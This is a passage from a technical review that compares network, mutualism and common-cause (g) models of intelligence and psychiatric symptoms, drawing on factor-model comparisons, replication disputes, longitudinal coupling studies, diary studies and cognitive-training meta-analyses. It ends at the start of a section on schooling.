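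An early comparison of network and factor models went wrong for technical reasons. The psychologist Dennis McFarland, who was sceptical of both approaches, reported in 2020 that networks fitted the partial correlations between WAIS-IV subtests better, and factor models fitted the ordinary correlations better. His earlier paper on the same battery, *Evaluation of multidimensional models of WAIS-IV subtest performance* (2017), had called it a fallacy to think that factor analysis can reveal the structure of human abilities.

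In *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020) examined McFarland's scripts and found that he had entered partial correlations into software that expects ordinary ones, so most of his fit figures were meaningless. A network model, like a factor model, has to be judged by the ordinary correlations it implies. McFarland had also proposed a model with four general factors, but infinitely many sets of loadings for that model fit the data equally well, and only one of the four factors was general.

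Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, fitted both network and factor models but declined to compare them because the networks had an unfair advantage. They had found the networks by searching the same data, whereas the factor models were fixed in advance. *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, a later reanalysis, found that both kinds of model generally fitted acceptably and called a direct comparison "not tenable" for the same reason.

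Kan and colleagues reduced this advantage by using two samples. They calculated all 105 partial correlations in the American sample of 1,800 people and removed those that were not significant at the .01 level, which left 53 edges. They then fitted this pattern of edges to the Hungarian sample of 1,112 people, re-estimated the strengths of the edges, and compared the network with the factor models in that sample.

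The network fitted well, with an RMSEA of .037 against .056 for the higher-order g model. RMSEA measures misfit, and values up to .05 count as good. The network also had the lowest AIC and BIC, which both weigh fit against the number of parameters, with BIC penalising each parameter more heavily. Kan and colleagues concluded that the results favoured the network approach over g theory.

The published AIC and BIC values are not quite comparable, however, because those for the three factor models count 15 extra parameters, apparently the means of the 15 subtests, and those for the network do not. The AIC adds 2 points per parameter and, in this sample, the BIC adds 7.01, so the gap between the two shows how many parameters were counted for each model. The count was 68 for the network and 51 for the g model. Judging by their degrees of freedom, the network used 68 parameters to describe the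 correlations and variances, and the g model used 36. The last column of the table removes this difference in counting.

| Model | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | RMSEA | AIC above network, as published | BIC above network, as published | BIC above network, same parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 130 (52) | .037 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bifactor | 263 (75) | .048 | 117 | 77 | −28 |
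| Measurement | 369 (82) | .056 | 210 | 134 | 29 |
| Higher-order g | 377 (84) | .056 | 213 | 127 | 22 |

With the same parameters counted, the network still beats the higher-order g model on both AIC and BIC. The network also keeps the best AIC, 87 points better than the bifactor model's, but the bifactor model now has the best BIC. Which model best summarizes the Hungarian scores therefore depends on how heavily one penalizes complexity.

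Kan and colleagues argue that even if a bifactor model fit better than a network, this would not support g, because the bifactor model conflicts with g theory and could describe scores well even if a network had produced them. This is reasonable, but the argument also applies to networks, which could describe scores well even if g had produced them, as the one-factor example with 120 edges showed.

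The table also shows that nearly all of the g model's misfit comes from the way the manual assigns subtests to four factors, and very little from the assumption that g explains the correlations among those factors. The measurement model, which omits g, has a chi-square of 369, and adding g raises it only to 377. *Model-Based Person Fit Statistics Applied to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale IV* reports that, in earlier analyses of standardization and clinical samples, a second-order model with g fitted the battery best. The network's success is thus weaker evidence against g than it first appears. Two subtests with similar instructions or materials might correlate a little more than their factors predict. A network can represent this extra correlation with a stronger edge, but a factor model specified in advance does not allow for it.

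The comparison would be fairer if researchers added such links to the g model in the American sample and then tested both models in the Hungarian one. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that factor models they did not consider might have fitted as well.

The good fit also does not show that the 52 missing edges are truly absent. With 1,800 people, a test at the .01 level misses an edge of .063 almost half the time. The study's firmest finding is that a network found in one country also describes scores in another, but a stable common cause would produce this result as easily as stable interactions would.

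### Whether symptom networks replicate

Researchers in psychiatry had been much less willing to assume that networks would replicate. Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, compared networks of depression and generalized anxiety symptoms in two large surveys, with 9,282 and 8,841 participants. Of the four kinds of network they used, the one based on plain correlations was stable, but the three that hold other symptoms constant were not. Across six networks of these three kinds, three from each survey, only 13 to 21 percent of the edges were consistent. Forbes and colleagues suspected that measurement error was the cause, since most surveys assess each symptom with a single question.

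Measurement error can create false edges. Suppose worry leads to insomnia and insomnia to fatigue, with correlations of .6 for each link and .36 between worry and fatigue. Worry and fatigue should be unrelated when insomnia is held constant. But if half of the variation in the insomnia answers is error, the partial correlation between worry and fatigue is .22, because controlling for those answers only partly controls for insomnia itself.

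Borsboom, Fried and colleagues (2017), in *False alarm?*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that every kind of network replicated very well, both between the two surveys and between random halves of each. They traced the disagreement partly to errors in how Forbes and colleagues implemented one kind of network. They also argued that different kinds of network should not be expected to agree. This is a strong objection to the figure of 13 to 21 percent, which counted only edges that were consistent across methods as well as across surveys.

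*False alarm?* also raised the problem of skipped questions. Interviewers often ask about further symptoms only if a person first reports a core one, and researchers record the skipped questions as "no". Suppose 20 percent of people report the core symptom, and two further symptoms each occur in half of this group, independently of one another. The two symptoms then correlate at .44 in the full data, although they are unrelated among the people who were asked about them.

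This damages the original criticism, but it also weakens the reply. If both surveys skip questions in similar ways, they will contain similar artificial correlations, and their networks will agree for a reason unrelated to depression. *Robustness and replicability of psychopathology networks* (Borsboom, Robinaugh and colleagues, 2018) describes the American and Australian networks as nearly identical. Such replication shows that a result is not a fluke of sampling, but it can also reproduce a flaw in the interview.

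Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2019) continued the dispute with smaller samples in *Quantifying the Reliability and Replicability of Psychopathology Network Characteristics*. They compared networks of 16 depression and anxiety symptoms from 403 people who answered twice, and reanalysed four networks of post-traumatic stress. In each network, 39 to 49 percent of the edges failed to replicate across the comparisons, yet the two depression and anxiety networks did not differ significantly on the standard statistical test.

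Fried and colleagues replied that this is not a contradiction. Two small groups will always differ slightly in average height, but that doesn't make heights unreliable. They also showed that the networks agreed better when estimated with rank correlations instead of the polychoric correlations that Forbes and colleagues had used. Polychoric correlations assume that each answer reflects an underlying continuous quantity, and they can be badly biased when few people choose the higher answers.

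| Comparison of the two occasions, one week apart | Polychoric correlations | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that reappeared with the same sign | 55 of 78 (71%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Edges that changed sign | 4 | 0 |
| Absent edges that stayed absent | 23 of 42 (55%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Edges between depression and anxiety that reappeared | 23 of 41 (56%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |

The improvement is clear, but 81 percent is less impressive given that about 65 percent of the first network's edges would have reappeared if the second network's 78 edges had been placed at random among the 120 possible pairs. Retesting the same people after a week should also be an easy test. Fried and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many edges should reappear in samples of this size.

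The non-significant test shows that chance could explain the differences between the networks, but not that the networks are the same. Fried and colleagues acknowledge that the test's power with such data is unknown. They add that failed replications do not discredit a method, any more than failed replications in psychology discredit the t-test. That is true, but someone who wants to know whether insomnia is linked to worry needs a reliable answer from the samples that researchers actually collect.

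### How much evidence each edge has

In the largest assessment so far, *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks*, Huth, Haslbeck and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 293 networks from 126 published papers. They calculated a Bayes factor for each edge rather than comparing pairs of networks. The evidence was inconclusive for a third of the edges. About half had weak evidence for or against their presence, with a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 or between 1/10 and 1/3. Fewer than 20 percent had strong evidence either way. The evidence was stronger in networks estimated from relatively large samples.

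Huth and colleagues stress that the published results are not necessarily wrong. Their study helps explain how the earlier dispute could last so long. If most edges have only weak support, two networks can look broadly alike while differing in many details, and each side can choose the comparison that suits its case.

The case for a sparse network over a common cause depends on evidence that the missing edges are really absent, and most published networks cannot provide that evidence.

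### Central symptoms

Many researchers try to identify the most important symptom in a network, usually with three measures of centrality. Strength is the sum of a symptom's edge weights, ignoring their signs. Closeness is high when short paths connect the symptom to all the others, with strong edges counting as short. Betweenness is the number of pairs of other symptoms whose shortest path runs through the symptom. Researchers hope that a central symptom makes others across the network worse and would therefore be a good target for treatment.

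Centrality is often unstable. Forbes and colleagues found in 2017 that 44 percent of symptoms ranked as the most influential on at least one measure in at least one of their six networks. In the sample of 403 people, a standard index of how well the order of centrality holds when participants are removed was .13, below the recommended minimum. Fried and colleagues agree that nobody should interpret that order. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of ICD-11 Complex Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Symptom Networks* describes two studies of post-traumatic stress that agreed on some central symptoms but not on others. One found that detachment was central, and the other found that reckless behaviour was.

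Some differences in estimated centrality are unavoidable. Fried, in *new paper on stability and accuracy of psychological networks*, imagines a network of eight symptoms whose edges are all equally strong, so every symptom is equally central. Any real sample would still produce a ranking of the symptoms, because chance makes some edges look stronger than others.

Larger samples would reduce this problem, but they would not make centrality a measure of causal importance. Suppose a common cause produces five symptoms that do not affect one another, and the sample is so large that sampling error disappears. The symptoms' loadings on the common cause would then determine every partial correlation and therefore every measure of centrality.

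| Symptom | Loading on the common cause | Strength | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .8 | 1.02 | 4 |
| B | .7 | .80 | 0 |
| C | .6 | .63 | 0 |
| D | .5 | .50 | 0 |
| E | .4 | .38 | 0 |

Symptom A is the most central in the network only because it is the best indicator of the common cause. Four of the six paths between other symptoms run through A, but curing it would not change any of those symptoms. In any model with one common cause and positive loadings, ranking symptoms by strength gives the same order as ranking them by loading, because each partial correlation is the product of two values, one for each symptom, that increase with the loadings.

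Centrality can mislead even when symptoms do affect one another. If insomnia, worry, pain and poor appetite are unrelated and each contributes to fatigue with an effect of .4, fatigue has a partial correlation of .55 with each of them. Its strength is therefore 2.22, compared with 1.48 for each of the others. Fatigue is the most central symptom but the worst one to treat, because it causes none of the others. The network also shows false edges of −.31 between the four causes, as happens when unrelated processes support the same third process.

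A central symptom may be influential. If fatigue caused the other four symptoms, it would again be the most central. But a cause, an effect or a mere indicator can each rank first, so the ranking alone gives little reason to choose a treatment.

Network researchers have largely accepted the warning. In their 2018 review, Borsboom and colleagues maintain that the overall structure of networks replicates well, but they report mixed results for centrality and caution against causal conclusions. In a 2022 paper, Borsboom adds that almost all networks probably lack some relevant symptoms, and he doubts that there is a single "true" network for the methods to find. He sees estimated networks mainly as a source of hypotheses, and hopes that new measures of centrality, based on models of how effects unfold over time, will help clinicians choose treatment targets.

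This weaker claim is sensible, but it reduces the value of the evidence. If an estimated network is only a source of hypotheses, a good fit or a plausible central symptom cannot also confirm the theory that symptoms cause one another.

### Direction

Even with perfect measurement and an unlimited sample, the direction of each edge would remain unknown. Suppose a survey finds partial correlations of .45 between worry and insomnia and between insomnia and fatigue, and none between worry and fatigue. A causal chain in either direction would fit these correlations as well as a model in which insomnia causes both worry and fatigue. If worry causes insomnia and insomnia causes fatigue, treating insomnia would relieve only fatigue. If the chain runs the other way, treatment would relieve only worry. If insomnia causes both, treatment would relieve both.

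A survey can still refute a theory that makes specific predictions beforehand. For example, a clear edge between worry and fatigue in accurate data would count against a network theory in which worry affects fatigue only through insomnia. Similarly, strongly unequal correlations among group factors would count against a single g. Few network studies have made such predictions, because network theories rarely specify which edges should be missing. Deciding whether worry or insomnia comes first requires measurements on more than one occasion.

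## Studies that follow people over time

Researchers can measure the same people more than once to see whether those with more of one ability or symptom later gain more of another. Several studies have found that people with better vocabulary later gain more in reasoning, and vice versa, as mutualism predicts. But this pattern can also appear when neither ability affects the other.

### Modelling gains

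Most of these studies use the latent change score model, which tries to explain each person's gain between two occasions. If V and R are a person's first scores in vocabulary and reasoning, the gains are

ΔV = a₁ + β₁V + γ₁R + residual

ΔR = a₂ + β₂R + γ₂V + residual

The *a* terms are constants. The β terms, called self-feedback, measure how an ability's gain depends on its own earlier level. They are usually negative, partly because high scorers have less room to improve and partly because people who scored high by luck tend to score lower next time. The γ terms, called couplings, measure how the gain depends on the other ability's earlier level, among people who started at the same level on the ability that is changing. Couplings are the nearest statistical counterpart of the links in the mutualism equation, but they reflect everything that happens between two test dates.

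Mutualism predicts positive couplings in both directions between reasoning and vocabulary. Investment theory, in which people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, predicts a positive coupling only from reasoning to vocabulary. In the g account, neither ability affects the other, and both improve together because g grows.

### Vocabulary and reasoning

In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues compared the three accounts in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on defining words and completing visual patterns, then retested 566 of them about a year and a half later.

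| Account | Couplings in the model | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | None | 30.1 (3) | .107 |
| Investment | Reasoning to vocabulary gains | 26.3 (3) | .099 |
| Mutualism | Both directions | 0.1 (2) | .000 |

The standardized coupling was .20 from vocabulary to reasoning gains and .14 from reasoning to vocabulary gains. By the AIC, the mutualism model was about 20 million times as likely as either rival to be the best of the three. But the g model let age affect the scores only through g. When the researchers also let age affect each test directly, mutualism's advantage over g on the BIC fell from 29 points to 7. By a common approximation, a 7-point difference corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, which is still good evidence but much weaker than before.

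The participants also barely improved. Their average reasoning score rose from 29.0 to 29.6 and their average vocabulary score from 58.6 to 59.0, and some of that gain may have come from practice. It is hard to study how abilities grow in late adolescence because so much of the change in a person's score is fluctuation.

The 2017 paper predicted stronger couplings in younger children, whose abilities grow faster. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, using data that Kievit received only after the journal had accepted the earlier paper. The 227 children took both tests at about 6, 7 and 8 years of age. Mutualism again fitted best, followed by investment theory and then g. Over the two intervals, the couplings were .33 and .45 from vocabulary to reasoning gains, and .22 and .28 from reasoning to vocabulary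 gains. All four were larger than in the older sample, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two from vocabulary to reasoning.

Kievit and colleagues tested whether the mutualism model had won simply because it is more flexible. They simulated 1,000 data sets of the same size in which only g grew, and the g model had the better AIC in 999 of them. In other simulations, a sample of 227 had a 73 percent chance of detecting a coupling of .1 and was almost certain to detect one of .2. The method can therefore identify this particular g model, but the simulations did not cover other ways in which coupling might appear without mutual influence.

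Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, followed 501 children from about age 7 to 13, including 129 with language disorder. They measured vocabulary by asking children to match spoken words to pictures, and reasoning by asking them to copy patterns with coloured blocks. In the whole sample, the couplings between vocabulary and reasoning ranged from .17 to .33. The paper's discussion gives a range of .13 to .28, apparently from the model that separates the two groups.

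Griffiths and colleagues found no sign that coupling was weaker in children with language disorder. If the couplings are causal, poor language would hold back reasoning too, which would explain why few children have only a language problem. But only 55 children with language disorder took part in the last round, after the pandemic closed schools, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also compared mutualism only with models that lacked one or both couplings, not with a g model.

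### Larger samples and null results

Much larger samples come from Math Garden, an online program where children practise arithmetic. Hofman (2024), in *A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models*, analysed counting and addition in 11,980 children, and multiplication and division in 12,368, at three points in a school year. Only models with coupling described both pairs accurately. Sampling error is a minor concern with so many children, but the skills in each pair are closely related. Counting is one way to add, so we would expect it to help, and children who practise more on the site probably improve at everything.

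The children's gains in the two skills also correlated beyond what the couplings explained. A general factor, g, would produce this extra correlation, but Hofman showed by simulation that mutualism can too. If four abilities interact and researchers measure only two, or if they observe only three of nine occasions, the unobserved interactions appear as correlated gains.

*Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills* (Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest null result. It followed 239 infants, some with an autistic older sibling, from about 8 months to 3 years. Growth in fine motor skills correlated .94 with growth in understanding language and .88 with growth in speaking. But starting level in one domain did not predict growth in the other. The four standardized couplings ranged from −.20 to .08, and none was significant.

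If general maturation drove both skills, we would expect their growth to be almost perfectly correlated, with no coupling between them. Hofman's simulations suggest that a supporter of mutualism might respond that skills change so much before age 3 that a score at 8 months misses most of the interaction. This may be true, but if mutualism is compatible with both coupling and its absence, neither result is a strong test of it. For a stronger test, supporters would have to say in advance how far apart the measurements should be.

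In their preregistered study *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German students in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Fluid intelligence did not significantly predict later gains in crystallized intelligence, although both mutualism and investment theory imply that it should. A sample of this size had roughly a three in four chance of detecting a coupling of .14, so the result is only modest evidence against the theories.

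### Coupling without influence

The most direct challenge to the 2017 result came from Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, who reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that the coupling of .20 applies only to people with equal initial reasoning scores. People with larger vocabularies also tended to start with higher reasoning scores (the correlation was .37), and high initial reasoning went with smaller gains (self-feedback was −.60). Adding the two routes together gives

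.203 + .374 × (−.602) = −.022

People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, on average, only when compared with people who had the same initial reasoning score.

Sorjonen and colleagues attribute the coupling to regression to the mean. Suppose two people get the same reasoning score, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the abilities correlate, the person with the larger vocabulary is more likely to have scored below their true reasoning ability and to do better next time, even if nobody's ability has changed. In their simulations, the model showed coupling where no true change had occurred, even when the tests were highly reliable.

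They also repeated the analysis with time reversed. They argue that if a large vocabulary led to larger reasoning gains, the effect should become negative in the reversed analysis. It remained positive, although weak and not significant.

Both checks are less decisive than they look. The table compares two invented populations in which vocabulary and reasoning correlate at .40 and scores on each test correlate at .68 with scores on the same test at the next occasion. In the first population, abilities never change and scores vary randomly around them. In the second, each new score is .6 times the person's previous score on that ability, plus .2 times their previous score on the other, plus random variation, and the population has reached a steady state.

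| Quantity | Fixed abilities | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback | −.48 | −.50 |
| Coupling | .19 | .25 |
| Coupling with time reversed | .19 | .16 |
| Effect on gains without adjusting for the starting score | .00 | .05 |

The first population confirms the criticism, since it has a coupling of .19 without any influence. But in the second, where influence produces the whole correlation of .40, the reversed coupling is still positive and the unadjusted effect is nearly zero. With 566 people, an effect of .05 would be hard to distinguish from none. Sorjonen and colleagues therefore showed that the 2017 data don't establish mutual influence, but not that it was absent.

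Statisticians also disagree about whether to adjust for the starting score. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* warns against comparing gains without this adjustment, because a person's expected gain depends on their starting score. But Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2025), in *ANCOVA versus change score for the analysis of two-wave data*, note that the adjusted analysis relies on the demanding assumption that researchers have measured all the relevant covariates. The 2017 study probably violates that assumption, because reasoning on a single day is an imperfect measure of a person's usual reasoning.

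Testing people a third time helps to distinguish the two populations. The first and third scores on a test correlate at .68 if abilities are fixed, but at only .50 if they influence each other. The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model uses this kind of information to split each score into a person's stable level and a temporary deviation from it. It then estimates whether a deviation in one ability predicts a later deviation in the other. In the 2019 study of young children, this model also showed positive effects in both directions. This result is probably the best available reply to the criticism, because stable differences between people cannot explain it.

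Removing people's stable levels does not rule out temporary common causes. A good teacher, a family crisis or a growth spurt could affect two abilities for a year and then fade. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) explains that an unmeasured factor that changes over time and influences both variables undermines a causal reading of the couplings between them.

Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) questioned this conclusion in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They simulated data with the same correlations and found that the random-intercept model gave an effect of .29 from associative learning to later fluid intelligence, but a non-significant .13 in the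 other direction. A model with no direct effects, only stable levels and a shared state that varied between occasions, also fitted very well.

All five of their models fitted very well, so 160 children were too few to choose between them. Sorjonen and colleagues recommend drawing a conclusion only when different models agree, which is sensible when the models estimate the same thing. But their time-reversed models and their model of unadjusted gains do not estimate the same thing, as the second population in the table shows, so we should expect some disagreement even when the influence is real.

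Comparing identical twins is another way to remove common causes, since they share their genes and much of their upbringing. Ritchie, Bates and Plomin tested 1,890 pairs five times between ages 7 and 16, and found that the twin who read better tended to score higher on later intelligence tests. A reanalysis, *Does Reading Cause Later Intelligence?*, separated lasting differences between twins from temporary ones and concluded that the effect might be an artifact, since one twin in a pair can have a stable advantage in both reading and intelligence.

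Finally, studies of only two abilities can miss other influences. Working memory could drive gains in both vocabulary and reasoning, and the link between the two could run through the environment, for example if schools place articulate children in harder classes. Kievit and colleagues mention the second possibility in their 2017 paper, and think it most likely that g and mutual influence operate together. They add that mutualism needs most, but not all, links between abilities to be positive. Studies of one pair at a time can't establish whether most links are positive.

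### Symptoms over years

Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism*, applied the same approach to mental health and measured several domains at once. Their first sample was 1,482 young people in Zurich, who reported on 42 symptoms and behaviours at about ages 13, 15, 17 and 20. The items formed four domains: anxiety and depression, aggression, attention problems and a lack of helpful behaviour. In one model, all change came from the p factor, and in the other, each domain could affect change in the others.

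The mutualism model fitted much better than the p model, by about 4,300 AIC points. But 15 of its 36 couplings were negative, and only 5 of the 36 were significant, 2 of them negative. Symptoms that mainly reinforce one another would not produce this pattern. The mutualism model also dropped the assumption that all change comes from p, so it may have fitted better only because that assumption is wrong. Likewise, in the studies of intelligence, a mutualism model can fit better than a strict g model even if it is wrong about how abilities influence one another.

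The second sample was 6,443 middle-aged and older Europeans, interviewed five times, mostly at two-year intervals. Here the fit measures gave conflicting results about which model of depression was better. Only two of the eight couplings between mood-related and motivation-related symptoms were significant, and both were positive but small (.06 and .11).

Aristodemou and colleagues conclude that neither theory fully explains how symptoms develop, and suggest combining them. They also note that a sleepless night makes a person tired the next day, and that such an effect may not appear in measurements taken a year apart.

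### Symptoms from hour to hour

Diary studies measure symptoms on a timescale that suits these effects better. A phone typically prompts people five to ten times a day, for a week or more, to rate how sad, worried or tired they feel. Researchers then usually fit a vector autoregressive model, which predicts each symptom from all the symptoms at the previous prompt:

Xᵢ(t) = mᵢ + Σⱼ φᵢⱼ(Xⱼ(t−1) − mⱼ) + residual

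Here mᵢ is the person's own average for symptom *i*. When *i* and *j* are the same symptom, φ measures its persistence, and when they differ, it measures how well one predicts the other. The φ values form a network with arrows. Partial correlations among the residuals form a second network without arrows, linking symptoms that rise and fall together within the same few hours.

With ten symptoms, there are 100 φ values to estimate for each person, but two weeks of five prompts a day give only 70 reports. Researchers therefore often use a multilevel version, which estimates an average network and lets individuals differ from it. The estimates are steadier, but the average network may describe few of the people in the study.

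Arrows in these networks show prediction, which a common cause can also produce. Suppose general mood at one prompt correlates at .8 with general mood at the next, and ratings of sadness and worry each reflect this mood plus an equal amount of independent error. The two ratings then correlate at .5. In the fitted model, each rating predicts the other's next value as strongly as its own, with a coefficient of .27, although neither affects the other. Influences that take only minutes appear in the network as connections without arrows, so their direction is lost.

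The network theory implies that people with depression have more strongly connected networks, but the evidence is inconsistent. In 2015, Madeline Pe and colleagues compared 53 people with major depression and 53 healthy people over a week and found denser networks in the depressed group, mainly among negative emotions. In 2017, Stijn de Vos and colleagues followed 27 depressed and 27 healthy people for 30 days, prompting them three times a day. Using a method that removes weak links, they found stronger connections in the healthy group. Individual networks varied widely, and their connectivity was unrelated to whether the person was depressed. The two studies differed in their questions, timing and statistics, so the second does not simply refute the first, but a basic prediction of the theory should not depend so much on such choices.

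### Does more persistent mood warn of relapse?

The simulated depression network could switch abruptly between health and illness, with hysteresis. Many systems of this kind recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. If mood behaves this way, low mood after a bad morning should last longer as relapse approaches, and entries in a phone diary might show the change before the person notices it.

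The usual measure is autocorrelation, the correlation between mood at one prompt and the next. After two prompts, 9 percent of a disturbance remains if the autocorrelation is .3, compared with 64 percent if it is .8. If the random disturbances stay the same size, a rise from .3 to .8 also makes the variance of mood about 2.5 times as large, so researchers look for increases in both autocorrelation and variance.

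Ingrid van de Leemput and colleagues reported supporting evidence in 2014, using diaries from 535 people in the general population and 93 patients with depression. People whose emotions showed higher autocorrelation and variance, and stronger correlations with one another, were more likely to shift into or out of depression later. But the study compared different people, and some may have more persistent moods and also be more prone to depression. It therefore did not show that a person's moods become more persistent before a relapse.

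A 2016 case study by Marieke Wichers, Peter Groot and colleagues followed the change within one person, a man with a history of depression who completed nearly 1,500 reports over 239 days while gradually reducing his antidepressant. Autocorrelation and variance rose before his symptoms returned. This closely matches the theory, but a single relapse cannot show how often the same rise occurs without a relapse, and reducing the drug could have directly affected how persistent his moods were.

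False alarms and missed relapses were common in a later study of bipolar disorder. In 2022, Fionneke Bos and colleagues reported on 20 patients who answered five questionnaires a day for four months. Eleven of them had a shift into depression or mania. A rise in autocorrelation increased the probability of an upcoming shift from about one in three to just under one in two, but shifts also occurred without one.

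Part of the difficulty is that estimates of autocorrelation are imprecise. With 50 prompts, an estimate of .3 has a 95 percent margin of error of about .26, so even a real rise to .5 could easily go unnoticed. Longer windows give more precise estimates but respond more slowly, so a warning could come too late. Autocorrelation may also add little to simpler measures. In 2019, Egon Dejonckheere and colleagues combined 15 diary data sets with 1,777 participants and found that complex measures of how emotions change over time barely improved predictions of well-being beyond the average and variability of each person's mood. That analysis compared people and did not track anyone towards relapse, but it suggests that a warning system should first be shown to predict better than a simple record of whether someone's mood is getting worse.

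## Experiments that change one ability or symptom

Surveys and diaries show which measures are correlated and which change first, but a common cause can produce both patterns. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random whom to train. If they train a random half of a group of children to improve their memory, the two halves will not differ systematically in g, upbringing or anything else before the training. A later difference in reasoning must then come from the training, though not necessarily through better memory.

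### What each account predicts

Take the mutualism simulation with 16 processes and links of .05, in which the final levels correlate at .51. People who happen to be one standard deviation above average in memory are on average .51 standard deviations above average in every other process. Now suppose that an experimenter raises memory by one standard deviation and holds it there. Each other process gains .05 directly from memory, plus .05 times the gain in each of the 14 others:

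gain = .05 + 14 × .05 × gain

gain = .05/(1 − 14 × .05) = .17

This figure was calculated for this report from the resting state of the 2006 model. In a pure common-cause model with the same correlation of .51, the gain is 0. Under mutualism, part of the correlation comes from effects on memory and from processes that improve both memory and the other ability. The experiment leaves these influences out, so the gain is much smaller than the correlation.

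Predictions also depend on what the training changes. The values in the table are calculated in the same way. They assume equal loadings in the common-cause model and, in the sampling model, Thomson's 100 bonds with 49 per test.

| Account | What the training improves | Gain on another test per 1.00 on the trained test |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Only what is unique to the trained test | 0 |
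| Common cause | g itself | 1.00 |
| Sampling | All the trained test's bonds equally | .49 |
| Mutualism, links of .05 | One process | .17, after further growth |

When the links differ in strength, some processes gain more than others. In the four-group simulation with the stronger links (.12 within groups and .03 between them), processes in the same group as the changed one gain .22 and the rest gain .12.

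### How large a study must be

A gain of .17 is small, and real training rarely raises an ability by a full standard deviation. If training raises memory by .30 standard deviations, mutualism with links of .05 predicts a gain of .05 in other abilities. The next table gives the number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain on a single test.

| Link | Correlation | Gain elsewhere per 1.00 | People per group if memory rises by 1.00 | People per group if memory rises by .30 |
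|---|---|---|---|---|
| .03 | .14 | .05 | 5,900 | 65,000 |
| .04 | .26 | .09 | 1,900 | 21,000 |
| .05 | .51 | .17 | 570 | 6,300 |
| .06 | .87 | .38 | 110 | 1,200 |

Testing everyone before training reduces the number of people a study needs. If scores before and after training correlate at .8, it needs only 36 percent as many, or about 2,300 instead of 6,300. The median group in this research has about 20 people, according to *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019). With groups that small and no earlier test, the chance of detecting a gain of .05 is about 5 percent, the same as the chance of a false positive when there is no gain. *Reliable gains?* likewise finds studies of transfer from working memory to fluid intelligence substantially underpowered. A single null result from such a study is almost no evidence against mutualism.

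### Training working memory

Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, and far transfer is improvement on dissimilar tasks. In *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarizes the effects as about .8 standard deviations on the trained or nearly identical tasks, .3 on other working-memory tasks and less than .1 on measures such as reasoning, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

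Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses. Near transfer from working-memory training averaged .30, or .19 after they corrected for unpublished null results and included only studies whose control groups also did something demanding. Typically developing children gained more than adults. With the same corrections, far transfer was zero, and it remained zero when they added training with music, chess and video games. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala consider the matter settled.

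This conclusion is sound as practical advice, because these programs do not noticeably raise intelligence. It also rules out a rise in g, which would improve reasoning about as much as memory. A common-cause model in which training improves only narrow skills fits the results easily. So does a sampling model in which practice mostly improves elements specific to the task, because gains then shrink as tasks become less alike. A sampling model in which practice improves all of a test's elements equally does not fit.

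Whether the training studies count against mutualism depends on how much working memory itself improved. If the gain of .8 on trained tasks were a real gain in working memory, links of .05 would predict far transfer of .13, which is more than the studies found. But much of the .8 is probably skill at one particular exercise. If the real gain is the .19 to .30 seen on other memory tasks, the predicted far transfer is only .03 to .05. Even a single ideal trial with as many participants as Sala and colleagues' analyses, about 22,000, would have a margin of error of just under .03. Their estimates are less precise than that because they combine small studies and correct for publication bias.

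Some trials do not test the theory, because the intervention did not change its target. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, six weeks of online practice improved performance on the practised tasks, but neither working-memory capacity nor fluid intelligence improved more than in the control groups. Every account predicts no far transfer when the trained ability does not improve.

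Sala and colleagues also analysed only scores taken immediately after training, whereas in the mutualism model a gain in one process spreads gradually, as the others grow. Suppose that people in the 16-process simulation reach 95 percent of their final level at age 18. If an experimenter then raised one process and kept it at the higher level, the others would make about 6 percent of their eventual gain in six weeks and half of it in about 15 months. A temporary boost would have even less effect. The resting state does not depend on starting values, so a gain eventually fades if the person's resources stay the same.

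*Training Working Memory for Two Years* partly answers the objection about timing. Working memory improved over two years, but neither of two broad intelligence factors improved significantly. The factor for crystallized intelligence changed by −.10 with a p-value of .38, which implies a 95 percent interval from about −.32 to .12. The study is therefore evidence against large transfer, but a gain of .05 is well within that interval.

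Van der Maas and colleagues had already warned in 2006 that such training might not raise general intelligence, so the null results are consistent with the theory. However, they do not support it, because a pure common-cause model predicts them more directly. They also make strong links from working memory to other abilities unlikely, which counts against versions of mutualism that put working memory at the centre of the network.

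### An extra year of school

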